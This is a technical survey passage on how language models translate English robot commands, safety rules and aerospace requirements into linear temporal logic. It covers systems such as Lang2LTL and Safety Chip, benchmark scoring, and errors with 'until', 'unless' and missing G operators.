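nl2spec leaves the final decision to a user who can read LTL. Lang2LTL has no such step: somebody gives a robot an order in English, the software turns it into a formula, and a planner turns the formula into a route. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, built it for navigation commands and tested it on city maps and on a four-legged robot.

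### From place names to a formula

Take the command "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank". Lang2LTL handles it in five steps:

1. GPT-4 copies out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The software matches each phrase to a landmark on the map. It turns the phrase and each landmark's description into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and picks the closest landmark. Here it finds `walmart` and `chase`.
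3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which gives "Go to A, but only after B".
4. A language model trained for this step translates the sentence into the lifted formula `F A ∧ (¬A U B)`.
5. The software puts the places back: `F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase)`.

The formula is correct, and weak until would mean the same here because the store is also a goal.

Translating with letters means the model doesn't have to learn the names of shops. It needs only about ten operators and five letters, so training sentences from one city also work in another. But in "Stay at A until B", the letter B doesn't show whether it stands for a place the robot can drive to or a signal it has to wait for, which is useful to know when choosing between strong and weak until. In the matching step, if the map contains two cafés with the same description, the software picks one at random instead of asking which is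 meant.

### The robot mission patterns and the training data

The formulas come from a catalogue like the one by Dwyer and colleagues, but for mobile robots. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derives 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in robotics papers and gives a template formula for each. Some describe movement, such as visiting places (`F A ∧ F B`) or patrolling them (`G F A ∧ G F B`). Others describe things to avoid (`G ¬A`) or reactions to an event (`G (A → F B)`).

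Liu and colleagues adopted 15 of these patterns and changed some of the formulas. By varying the number of places from one to five, they obtained 47 formula templates, for which they collected 1,156 English commands. They then swapped the letters to produce 2,125 different formulas and 49,655 commands. The last figure makes the data look more varied than they are, because each original command appears about 43 times on average with different letters. By comparison, the dataset for NL2TL, the translator by Chen and colleagues, has 605 formula shapes, although they are much shorter on average.

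### Accuracy in new cities and on new formulas

For the main test, Liu and colleagues put landmarks from 21 cities into commands from this dataset, with 100 commands per city. GPT-4 had rephrased the landmarks' names so that they weren't copied directly from the map. Lang2LTL translated 81.83% of the commands correctly, far more than GPT-4 did with examples in its prompt. Lang2LTL found the place names correctly 98.01% of the time and matched them to the map correctly 98.20% of the time. If the second figure applies to each name separately, the system would match all four names in a four-name command about 93% of the time.

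The cities were new to the system, but the commands used the same 47 templates. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the translation step on its own, withholding different parts of the data from training:

- New wording: the model has seen the formula, but not this sentence for it.
- New formula: the model has seen the pattern, but not with this number of places. It might have to order four places after practising with two, three and five.
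- New formula type: the model has never seen the pattern.

The specially trained models did best on new wording. Accuracy fell on new formulas and fell further on new types. Only GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted with examples, translated a meaningful share of the new types correctly, mainly short formulas and ones that shared parts with known types. Liu and colleagues call this an open problem. Accuracy also dropped, to 49.40%, on one set of commands that other researchers had collected.

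The researchers sorted the trained models' mistakes on new wording into five categories. The examples below are invented for the store (A) and the bank (B), where the correct formula is `F A ∧ (¬A U B)`:

| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The output is not a valid formula | `F A ∧ (¬A U)` |
| The formula belongs to another pattern | `F (B ∧ F A)` |
| The number of places is wrong | `F C ∧ (¬C U A) ∧ (¬A U B)` |
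| The places are in the wrong positions | `F B ∧ (¬B U A)` |
| The formula is valid but fits no known pattern | `F A ∧ (A U B)` |

The last error was the most common in all three trained models. It is probably also one of the easier ones to catch, because a program can compare the output with the list of templates and reject anything that isn't on it. But the program would also reject a correct formula for a requirement that the list doesn't cover.

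A formula from the wrong pattern passes such a check. `F (B ∧ F A)` requires a visit to the bank and a visit to the store then or later, but it also allows an earlier visit to the store. A robot that drives to the store, then the bank, then the store again satisfies the formula, even though the user said "only after the bank".

### Fifty-two commands and six failures

For the robot test, Liu and colleagues trained the translator further on 120,000 commands made by joining pairs of existing ones with "and" or "or". They then gave a Spot robot 58 commands in two indoor environments. Lang2LTL handled 52 of them correctly, or about 90%. The robot carried out 40 of these and refused the other 12 as impossible. The paper's summary mentions the 52 correct commands, and the total of 58 comes from the full lists.

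All six failures came from the translation step, and the researchers attribute them to commands unlike the training data. Three of them were:

- "visit counter at least six times"
- "Visit the counter at least 2 times and at most 5 times"
- "either go to bookshelf then desk A, or go to couch"

Lang2LTL correctly translated "at least five times". "At least six times" is no harder for a person to understand, but it requires a longer formula, and the model may never have been trained on one that long.

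The researchers gave the same commands to Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes a short program for the robot. By their count, it produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 commands. It succeeded on two of the six that Lang2LTL got wrong, including one containing "at least six times", which is easy to write as a loop.

### Two rules that block each other

Some of the 12 refused commands are plain contradictions, such as going to the counter but never visiting it. Others are probably impossible because of the floor plan, such as reaching the counter without passing through the doorway. Two are harder to judge. In one, the robot must not go to the desk until it has been to the bookshelf, and must not go to the bookshelf until it has been to the desk. The other has the same form, with a table and a classroom.

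Liu and colleagues count both as correctly refused. They don't print the generated formulas or discuss the choice of until, so the following analysis applies the definitions of the operators to the templates in their appendix. The two candidates for the first command are:

- Strong: `(¬desk U shelf) ∧ (¬shelf U desk)`
- Weak: `(¬desk W shelf) ∧ (¬shelf W desk)`

| What the robot does | Trace | Strong | Weak |
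| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits neither place | { } { } { } { } … | false | true |
| Visits only the couch | { } {couch} { } { } … | false | true |
| Visits the shelf, then the desk | { } {shelf} {desk} { } … | false | false |

With strong until, the robot must reach both places but can't reach either one first. It must therefore arrive at both in the same state, which is impossible unless the places overlap. With weak until, the robot can obey by staying away from both.

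The appendix has a template for this kind of ban, called "Past Avoidance". Its formula is `¬a W b`, and according to the explanation beside it, b may never hold. If the translator used this template, the command was satisfiable and the robot should not have refused it. By that standard, Lang2LTL handled 50 of the 58 commands correctly.

The translator may instead have chosen "Ordered Visit", the template for the store and the bank, which uses strong until and makes the later place a goal. This reading has some support because "not … until" usually implies that the event will happen, and under this reading the refusal was correct.

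Watching the robot doesn't show which reading it uses, because it stands still whether it refuses the command or obeys it by visiting neither place. Its behavior would differ if the user added "and go to the couch". The robot would drive to the couch and avoid the desk and the shelf under the weak reading, but it would refuse to move under the strong one, and the user may not know why.

### What the templates decide in advance

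The user who gave that command didn't choose between U and W. Liu and colleagues had made the choice when they wrote the template, and they had changed it from the original. This table compares four of their templates with those of Menghi and colleagues. The formulas for "at most once" are written out for that case, and the newer one is in a shorter equivalent form:

| Command | Menghi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | A trace that only the newer formula accepts |
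| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at a until b | `a U b` | `a W b` | {a} {a} {a} … |
| Avoid a until b | `¬a U b` | `¬a W b` | { } { } { } … |
| After a, never b | `G (a → G ¬b)` | `G (a → X G ¬b)` | {a, b} { } { } … |
| Visit a at most once | `¬F (a ∧ X F a)` | `¬F (a ∧ F (¬a ∧ F a))` | {a} {a} { } … |

The newer formula is weaker in every row. The change seems right for the last command, because the older formula counts every state the robot spends in a room as a visit, while the newer one counts a continuous stay as one visit.

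The older catalogue's example for the second command fits its formula badly. In the example, if a robot enters one location, it should not have visited another location before. A robot that never enters either location obeys this instruction but violates the formula.

Liu and colleagues weren't fully consistent about "until" either. Their table uses weak until for waiting, but the prompt they gave GPT-4 for comparison translates "wait at b till you see h" with strong until, as `b U h`. Either the reference formulas differ from the table, or the prompt included an example translation that would be marked wrong in the test.

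"Then" has at least three templates. For the command "Go to the kitchen, then the office", with k for the kitchen and o for the office, the sequenced version is `F (k ∧ F o)`. The ordered version also forbids visiting the office before the kitchen. The strictly ordered version also forbids a second visit to the kitchen before reaching the office.

| Trace | Sequenced | Ordered | Strictly ordered |
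| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {k} {o} { } { } … | true | true | true |
| {k} { } {k} {o} { } … | true | true | false |
| {o} {k} {o} { } { } … | true | false | false |

Liu and colleagues' examples pair "followed by" with the sequenced template and "in that exact order without repetitions" with the strict one. A user who says only "then" gets whichever formula the training data paired with similar sentences. The sequenced formula allows an early visit to the office, which is probably harmless for a delivery but dangerous if the robot has to disinfect itself in the kitchen first.

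The translation of "only after" depends on whether the sentence also states a goal. "Go to A, but only after B" translates to `F A ∧ (¬A U B)`, which requires the robot to visit both. "You may enter A only after B" is a permission, so `¬A W B` is enough. If the translator uses the first template for the second sentence, the robot will go to both places even though the command didn't require it to go to either.

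The appendix has no template for some meanings. It lacks plain `a U b`, so no template expresses a command to keep a corridor closed until the floor is clean while also requiring that the floor be cleaned. It also lacks `F G a`, the formula for "go to the dock and stay there".

Choosing between templates is hard for people too. Two of the researchers behind the robot catalogue independently matched 436 requirements from existing robot software to its patterns. The catalogue couldn't express 66 of them, and at least one of the two found another 102 ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, yet they chose the same patterns for only 112. Menghi and colleagues present the catalogue as a way to reduce ambiguity, and it does make the alternatives explicit, but somebody still has to ask the user which one is right.

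### Turning "never" into a barrier

Lang2LTL's formulas specify what a robot should do. The same approach can also restrict a robot whose actions come directly from a language model. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) use it for a software module that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

A designer writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them one at a time, and an expert in LTL checks the formulas. The software joins the formulas with ∧ and converts the result into an automaton, whose current state records which bans and duties apply. When the robot's language model proposes an action, the software works out which propositions would change and which state the automaton would move to. If that state cannot lead to an acceptable end, the software blocks the action. GPT-4 then explains which rule the action would have broken, and the robot's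 language model tries again.

The translation prompt teaches GPT-4 with examples like these, shown here with shortened names for the propositions:

| English rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| never go to A | `G ¬at(A)` |
| please do not pick up A | `G ¬holding(A)` |
| if you open A, you can never open B after that | `G (open(A) → G ¬open(B))` |
| don't go to B until you go to A | `¬at(B) W at(A)` |
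| if you switch on A, you have to switch it off later | `G (on(A) → F ¬on(A))` |

The second rule contains no temporal word, but its translation in the example includes the G that people often forget. "Always" doesn't occur in the translation examples. A rule that applies every time usually begins with "if", and the outer G expresses "always". In Lang2LTL's robot commands, "always" occurs only in "always avoid", which means "never".

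The third formula is slightly too strong because it treats "open" as a state instead of an action. If the oven is already open when the robot opens the fridge, the formula is false even though the robot has not opened the oven afterwards. The software would make the robot close the oven before opening the fridge.

One of the prompt's examples is backwards. For "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", it gives `¬holding(A) W at(B)`, which forbids picking up A before going to B and allows the robot to go to B without it. The next example has the correct order, so this looks like a mistake, but GPT-4 might copy it.

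Yang and colleagues also switch between weak until (W) and strong until (U). The prompt uses W for "don't … until" and "before", while an illustration in the paper translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with U. The choice affects when the robot can finish. Since F and U set no deadline, the software checks these duties only when the robot tries to stop. In one example, the robot puts a book on its shelf and declares the job finished, but the software rejects this because two rules require the robot to visit the television and put the mail on a table afterwards. If the pie rule uses strong until, a robot sent to fetch a newspaper can't finish until it has put the fish away, even if it never goes near the pie.

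This amounts to taking the weak view of an unfinished run while the robot is working and the neutral view when it tries to stop. A robot that always had another task to do could therefore postpone its obligations forever.

### How much the translation matters

Yang and colleagues tested the module in a simulated household with one to five rules per task. One set of tests used only rules about the order and number of visits to four rooms, while the other also included rules about objects, such as closing a fridge after opening it.

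| Rules given as | Rooms: safe | Rooms: task done | Objects: safe | Objects: task done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Formulas, unchecked | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Formulas, checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Even unchecked formulas made the robot much safer than English rules in a prompt did, but it completed fewer tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to mistranslated rules. The researchers define an unsafe run as one that enters a state the automaton forbids, and the module is designed to block exactly those states, so the 100% safety rate with checked formulas shows only that the enforcement works. Whether the formulas express what the designer wanted depends on the experts.

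Lang2LTL justifies that step by citing Greenman and colleagues' claim that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. The error rates in that study support the claim in general, but an expert who reads U as weak until could still approve the pie rule without noticing the extra requirement.

On a real Spot robot with up to ten checked rules, the module again kept every run safe and completed 98% of the tasks. When the rules were in the prompt instead, only 34% of runs were safe, and no run with more than five rules was safe.

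### Later systems

An expert can't check every formula if the software writes new ones while the robot is moving. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, RoboGuard. Its designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a separate language model applies them to the robot's current map. When the robot discovers a person, for example, the model can add a formula that keeps the robot from driving into them. The broad "never" in the rule becomes a set of bans on particular actions and places, which changes with the map.

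RoboGuard joins the formulas with ∧ and checks the robot's whole plan with an automaton. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always obeys the generated formulas, but they note that safety still depends on whether those formulas match the designer's intention. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas, and the researchers name temporal requirements as one cause. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing LTL, it omitted some rules and wrote others incorrectly.

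More recent models still make many translation errors. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate household safety rules and checked whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. GPT-5.5 translated 71.4% of the rules correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 76.4%, and neither made syntax errors. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 (82.1%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (84.5%), did better.

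The paper's general patterns also show how easy it is to omit a G. The pattern for bans includes one, as in `G ¬p`, but the pattern for "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off" is `p → F q`, without a G. Read literally, this second formula applies only if the stove is on at the start, though Zhan and colleagues may intend an outer G that they don't print.

Other systems avoid translating the most important rules, or use a different target language. In *LogicGuard* (2025), experts write the safety rules directly in LTL, and a language model only proposes additional formulas that make the robot more efficient. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a special-purpose language for rules about software agents, which its system converts into first-order logic. The system then restricts what the agent's model can generate, which rules out forbidden actions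 before any check. The paper reports 100% compliance, but as with the safety chip, this is compliance with the formal rules. Language models can write those rules from an English policy, which brings back the translation problem.

Laboratory rules are often simple bans, and *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) expresses them without temporal operators. Its translator fills in a form with fields for the hazard type, the substances, the actions, the condition to check and the response. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check before every pouring, transferring or mixing action, and the software blocks the action if the container already holds the other substance. Repeating this check replaces the operator `G` ("always").

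This prevents the translator from omitting the G, but it can still get the condition wrong. On rules from sources it hadn't seen in training, LabGuard's condition exactly matched the reference in only 23.1% of cases. The rate of unsafe events was 23.8%, compared with 39.5% when the same kind of monitor used a language model without the special training.

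## Which temporal words language models mistranslate, and how accuracy is scored

LabGuard avoids temporal operators, but most requirements for spacecraft or communication systems need them. Two recent studies used general-purpose language models to translate such requirements and printed some of the incorrect formulas.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), Ma, Wen and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that keeps the craft or its solar panels pointed at the sun and one that controls thrusters and fuel. The requirements average 43.7 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15.3 in academic test sets, and 63.2% have at least two layers of nested conditions. Two annotators translated each requirement independently, and a senior engineer reviewed the agreed formulas. GPT-4o (2024) translated 49 of the 112 correctly (43.8%)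 without any examples in its prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) translated 34.8% correctly. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the atomic propositions, so its main difficulty was combining them.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 15 requirements from seven public specification documents. The prompt included two worked examples. Each model translated each requirement in five separate sessions, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand.

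| Model | Correct on one attempt | At least one of five correct | Pairs of attempts with the same formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% | 43% |

Newcomb and Ochoa consider the first column the most relevant for industry, because picking the correct formula out of five takes some knowledge of temporal logic. The published rates imply roughly 115 wrong formulas. In 18 cases an expected temporal operator was missing, but the researchers don't report which one. More often, the formula left out part of the requirement (32 cases) or contained a badly formed proposition (29).

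### A missing G

One of the printed formulas is GPT 5.2's translation of the first requirement, which Newcomb and Ochoa classify as an easy "simple implication":

(f ∨ ¬a) → X e

Without a G in front, `(f ∨ ¬a) → X e` constrains only the first two states. The trace {a} {a, f} {a} {a} … satisfies it because neither f nor ¬a holds in T₀. The same trace violates `G ((f ∨ ¬a) → X e)` because f holds in T₁ but e does not hold in T₂.

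The researchers judged all 30 formulas for this requirement correct, which they are if the rule applies only when the system starts. But a rule in a software specification usually applies every time its condition holds, so the researchers may well have assumed a G that the formulas lack, as some of Greenman's participants did.

Reference formulas disagree about this G too. Ma and colleagues print the nl2spec sentence "If b holds, next c holds until a holds or always c holds" as a typical benchmark example, but with the G that nl2spec's own formula lacks:

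G (b → X ((c U a) ∨ G c))

A model that includes the G is therefore right by one standard and wrong by the other.

Neither study counts missing Gs separately, so there is no figure to compare with the students' errors in Greenman's first study.

### "Unless" and "except"

One aerospace requirement concerns a craft that can calculate its angles from two navigation modules. While it uses both, the angle must be a weighted average of the two readings, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". With shortened names, the formulas are:

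- GPT-4o: `G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → avg)`
- Reference formula: `G (dual → (avg U (single ∨ gps)))`

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as wrong because it treats "unless" as a plain negation, whereas they take it to mean "until". But their own formula uses strong until, so it requires the craft to switch to one module or regain its GPS signal eventually. Replacing U with W removes that demand:

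| What happens | Trace | GPT-4o | Reference | Reference with W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The craft uses both modules forever | {dual, avg} {dual, avg} {dual, avg} … | true | false | true |
| It switches to one module | {dual, avg} {dual, avg} {single} {single} … | true | true | true |
| It switches both modules off | {dual, avg} { } { } … | true | false | false |

GPT-4o's formula looks like the best of the three. On the first trace, the craft does what the sentence asks but violates the reference formula. On the third, the requirement no longer applies because the craft has stopped using the modules. If dual navigation can end only with one of the two named events, GPT-4o's formula and the version with W are equivalent. GPT-4o's real score may therefore be slightly higher than 49.

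The models did make a serious error with "except". In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, a requirement permits manual override of an automatic control mode except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. Let a mean that the automatic mode is active, p that override is permitted, and e and h that the two conditions apply. GPT 5-mini wrote

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

As Newcomb and Ochoa point out, this formula does not restrict override during EMCON or HERO, because the left side of the arrow is then false. The X causes another problem, which they don't discuss. If EMCON starts in the next state, the formula requires override to be permitted in exactly the state where the rule forbids it. A formula that covers both the permission and the ban is

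G (a → (p ↔ ¬(e ∨ h)))

| Trace | Obeys the rule? | GPT 5-mini | Corrected formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, e, p} {a, e, p} … | no | true | false |
| {a, p} {a, e} {a, e} … | yes | false | true |

Only 5 of the 30 attempts at this requirement were correct, the lowest rate in the study. Another permission, "It shall only be possible for the user who initiated the call to talk", had the second-lowest rate, with 8 of 30 correct. The same sentence limits other users to listening, and many formulas covered only one of the two roles. All 30 attempts were correct for a longer requirement about retrying a failed setup until one of several events occurs. Its wording is closer to the structure of an LTL formula.

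Neither study gives a separate error count for "unless" or "except". Ma and colleagues group errors with "unless" and "if" under "conditional confusion".

### Timing that the sentence only implies

In another aerospace requirement, the output "will be set" to one of four navigation computations while a certain mode is valid. If `set` means that the output has one of these four values, the formulas are:

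- GPT-4o: `G (valid → set)`
- Reference formula: `G (valid → F set)`

The reference formula gives the craft time to choose a computation, while GPT-4o's formula requires a correct output in every state of the mode, including the first. GPT-4o may have translated "will be set" as a list of permitted values, which is a possible reading but too strict if the choice takes time.

The reference formula uses F, which sets no limit on how late an event can happen. The formula is therefore true on the trace {valid} {valid} { } {set} { } …, even though the output is set only after the mode has ended. Adding a deadline would prevent this.

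A third requirement says that a craft should start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command and ultimately reduce its deviation to less than 2 degrees. Ma and colleagues' own translator, running on GPT-4o, used F for both parts:

G (command → (F adjust ∧ F small))

They replaced the first F with X, so the adjustment starts in the next state. This is closer to the English because F sets no deadline, but the length of a step still depends on the sampling rate.

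Some sentences have several equally plausible timings. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" has the same three possible timings as a "whenever" rule. Saha and colleagues found that the reference formulas in two datasets consistently use the less strict reading of such timing, so a model that chooses a stricter but reasonable reading loses points on those datasets.

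### Strong until where weak until was meant

It is unclear how often general-purpose models write U when the writer meant W. Ma and colleagues' list of LTL operators omits W, as does nl2spec's prompt. Newcomb and Ochoa also work without W, and they explain `a U b` as true if a holds "at least until b becomes true", which leaves out the requirement that b happen. Their perfect score for the retry rule therefore doesn't show whether the models chose correctly between strong and weak until.

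Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, count how often their own specially trained translator confuses until-operators. They read 100 wrong formulas that had passed automatic checks, and 28 of them confused U, W and R. If that sample is typical, about one in seven of all the system's translations contains such an error. Most often it wrote W or R where the reference formula has U, the opposite of the error that nl2spec's glossary makes more likely.

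Software generated many test sentences from formulas, so they can't show whether a model would translate an engineer's "until" as strong or weak. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a template turns every `φ U ψ` into "φ holds until ψ holds", which makes "until" strong by construction. NeuroNL2LTL's intermediate language writes the weak operator W as "weakly until", which engineers hardly ever use.

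### Deadlines and the number of X operators

The clearest published example of a wrong number of X operators is nl2spec's `X X b` for "in the next two steps". GPT 5-mini's override formula has a related error, an extra X, although the sentence it translates contains no deadline.

No study discussed here counts these errors. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements such as "response within 5 seconds" because they said LTL cannot express them, although it can once the sampling rate is fixed. Andresel and colleagues included some bounded responses, written with nested X operators, in a set of 70 sentences, but they scored the set as a whole.

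### The right operators in the wrong place

Wrong scope is probably more common than a wrong choice of operator, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 errors that Quansah and Bonnah read. For example, their system might write `(p U q) → r` instead of `p U (q → r)`. On the trace {p} {q} { } { } …, the first formula is false because p holds until q does, but r doesn't hold in the first state. The second is true because q is false in the first state, so `q → r` already holds there.

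Ma and colleagues attribute nearly half of GPT-4o's errors to lost nesting and nearly half to misread timing. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* reports a small test in which ChatGPT had to list the possible readings of five ambiguous sentences. Eleven of its 14 formulas matched a reading the researchers had identified. ChatGPT's main error was attaching a rule about avoiding something to the wrong part of the timeline.

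### One translator, scores from 2% to 100%

The same translator can get very different scores in different studies:

| Test | nl2spec | NL2TL | Lang2LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short academic sentences, identical text required | 90–91% | 96–97% | – |
| Aerospace requirements, judged by experts | 56.3% | 65.2% | – |
| Three robot and traffic scenarios, with placeholders | 88–92% | 100% | 100% |
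| The same scenarios, with real names | 30–35% | 46–60% | 39–74% |
| NeuroNL2LTL's test set | – | 6.8% | 2.1% |

The first two rows come from Ma and colleagues, who ran nl2spec on GPT-4o. The scenarios come from a benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) by English, Walker and colleagues, who ran nl2spec on GPT-4.1-mini. *GinSign* (2025) reports Lang2LTL's results on the same scenarios.

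The last row comes from Quansah and Bonnah's collection of 218,871 requirements and formulas from 13 fields. They reserved a tenth of the collection for testing. Each requirement comes with definitions of the letters to use in its formula, such as q for "obstacle detection active". A correct formula must use these letters and be equivalent to the reference formula. For example, if the reference for "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle" is `G (q → F s)`, a model that writes `G (p → F r)` has translated the temporal words correctly but gets no credit, because its letters stand for something else.

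On this test, GPT-4o scored 8.3% without examples and 14.7% with five. Quansah and Bonnah say the language models failed mainly because they used names that didn't match the definitions or invented new ones. About a third of the formulas GPT-4o wrote without examples were also not valid LTL. The 8.3% score is therefore poor evidence of how well GPT-4o understands "always" or "until".

Lang2LTL's 2.1% has a different explanation. It was designed for simple sequences of navigation goals, and Quansah and Bonnah found that it could not represent the nested formulas in their test. They acknowledge that the older systems were not built for this kind of input.

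Even NeuroNL2LTL scored only 27.8%. Of the 100 errors that Quansah and Bonnah read, 69 involved scope or the choice of until-operator, and only 26 involved propositions or their definitions.

### Scoring each stage separately

English and colleagues built their benchmark to show where a translation goes wrong. One of its sentences says that at every moment a robot must do at least one of three things: drop off a long chair at the loading dock, wait, or look for a wine glass. The benchmark has a separate score for each of four stages:

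1. Lifting: find the phrases that describe the three actions.
2. Translation: turn the sentence with placeholders into `G (A ∨ B ∨ C)`.
3. Grounding: match each phrase to a name the robot knows, such as `deliver(bench, loading_dock)` for the chair.
4. Verification: check the finished formula on one trace that should satisfy it and one that should violate it.

| Measure | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
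| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with the correct phrases (GPT-4.1-mini) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation with placeholders (nl2spec) | 89.1% | 91.6% | 88.4% |
| Translation with placeholders (NL2TL) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every name in a sentence right (best result) | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Whole process (NL2TL) | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Grounding is clearly the weakest stage, especially in the warehouse, which has 80 types of object.

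The last two rows contradict each other, though, if a correct result needs every name to be right. The whole process is scored as correct on 46.2% of warehouse sentences, but the best grounding method gets all the names right in only 13.0%. The scores for the whole process are almost identical to those for the verification stage, so both are probably based on the two traces. A formula with a wrong name can pass that test. If a model writes `search(cup)` instead of `search(wine_glass)`, its formula still accepts a trace where the robot always waits and rejects one where it does nothing.

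Two traces may also be too few to detect the wrong "until". For example, {locked} {clear} {clear} … satisfies both `locked U clear` and `locked W clear`, and { } { } { } … violates both.

### What each scoring method misses

Ma and colleagues count an "exact match" when two experts judge two formulas to be equivalent. Their "binary accuracy", which they use for the academic sentences, is stricter because it requires identical text. By that standard, `¬F lab` is wrong if the reference formula is `G ¬lab`, although both mean that the robot never enters the lab. Text comparison would especially understate the accuracy of GPT 5.2, which was the most accurate model on a single attempt in Newcomb and Ochoa's study but also the least consistent, sometimes expressing the same meaning in several ways.

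Ma and colleagues also report BLEU, a measure of how much two texts overlap. A dangerous formula can have a high BLEU score. For example, the alarm rule that is too weak, `G (alarm → open)`, differs from `G (alarm → G open)` by one symbol. GPT-4o's BLEU score on the aerospace requirements was 0.76 out of 1, although fewer than half its formulas were correct.

An automatic equivalence check avoids both problems, but its verdict is only as good as the reference formula. One sentence in English and colleagues' benchmark says that a robot must keep taking a photo until a traffic light turns red infinitely often. The reference formula has the form

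photo U G F red

This is equivalent to `G F red`. If red occurs infinitely often from some state on, it also does so from T₀, so the "until" can be satisfied immediately, whether or not a photo is taken. An equivalence check would therefore accept a translation that specifies the wrong object to photograph or omits the photo.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how dangerous an error is. Newcomb and Ochoa's labels are more informative. They found 23 errors where a formula could be true although the system violated the requirement, and 7 where a formula added an implication the requirement didn't contain. This suggests that the models more often make a rule too weak, which is the kind of error that is harder to notice.

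### Problems with the test sets

English and colleagues generated thousands of sentences from only 43 templates, 36 of which came from the nl2spec test set. Some of the reference formulas in that set are wrong. If the benchmark kept them, a translator could score 100% only by reproducing the errors. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* criticises existing datasets more generally for expanding a few templates by swapping propositions.

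A model may also have seen test material before. Saha and colleagues removed up to 48.43% of a dataset's entries because of overlap between training and test data, trivial formulas, ambiguous timing or unsuitability for finite traces. They reworded 4.27% of the remaining entries, mostly to replace unclear references such as "there" with the name of the place. Andresel and colleagues dropped 15 of the 137 examples in their translator's library because they overlapped with nl2spec's test sentences.

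The aerospace requirements are confidential, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. But outsiders also can't check the reference formulas, except for the few that Ma and colleagues print, one of which uses the wrong "until".

### Tests that seem to be missing

Searches found no study that tests whether the newest models distinguish strong until from weak until, or that gives language models the questions Greenman and colleagues used to test people. Saha's results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Zhan's for GPT-5.5 are overall accuracy scores, which don't show how a model interprets the until operator, U.

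The existing questions would be a good start, especially the request to describe `(red U blue) ∧ G red` in English, which exposed how people misread U.

Translation needs a separate test, since a model may correctly define U as requiring the end event and still use it for every "until". The test sentences should give enough context to show which meaning is intended. For example, "Keep the gate locked until a technician signs in; on some days nobody comes" needs weak until, and "Keep the corridor closed until you have finished cleaning it, which you must do today" needs strong until. A model that writes U for both is translating the word "until" without using the context.

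## Catching a wrong reading before the formula is used

A translator that writes U for every "until" will sometimes be wrong, but an engineer can often discover this before a planner or monitor uses the formula. Take the rule "After an alarm the arm must stay still until an operator resets it". Let a mean "the alarm is on", s "the arm is still" and r "an operator is pressing reset". Three formulas are plausible:

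- Strong: `G (a → (s U r))`. After every alarm, the arm must stay still until a reset, and a reset must come.
- Weak: `G (a → (s W r))`. After every alarm, the arm must stay still until a reset, or forever if none comes.
- First state only: `a → (s W r)`. This is the weak formula without its G, so it applies only to an alarm in T₀.

Each formula implies the one below it.

### Three runs, three questions

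| What happens | Trace | Strong | Weak | First state only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever resets the arm | {a, s} {s} {s} {s} … | false | true | true |
| The arm ignores a second alarm | {a, s} {r} { } {a} { } … | false | false | true |
| Alarm and reset coincide | {a, r} { } { } { } … | true | true | true |

The author of the requirement doesn't have to read the formulas or the traces. Each run becomes a yes-or-no question:

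1. The alarm comes on and the arm stops. Nobody ever resets it, and it never moves again. Has the arm broken the rule?
2. An operator resets the arm after an alarm. Later there is a second alarm, and the arm keeps moving. Has it broken the rule?
3. An operator is already pressing reset when the alarm comes on, and the arm never stops. Has it broken the rule?

If the author answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, only the weak formula is left. If both answers are "yes", the strong formula is left, and if both are "no", the formula that applies only to the first state is left. "Yes" followed by "no" rules out all three, but would fit `a → (s U r)`, which was not on the list.

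The wording of the first question can affect which formula is chosen. If the question were "Is this acceptable?", a factory manager might well say no, because an arm that never moves again is bad for business. That answer would select the strong formula, even though the manager may not think the arm did anything wrong.

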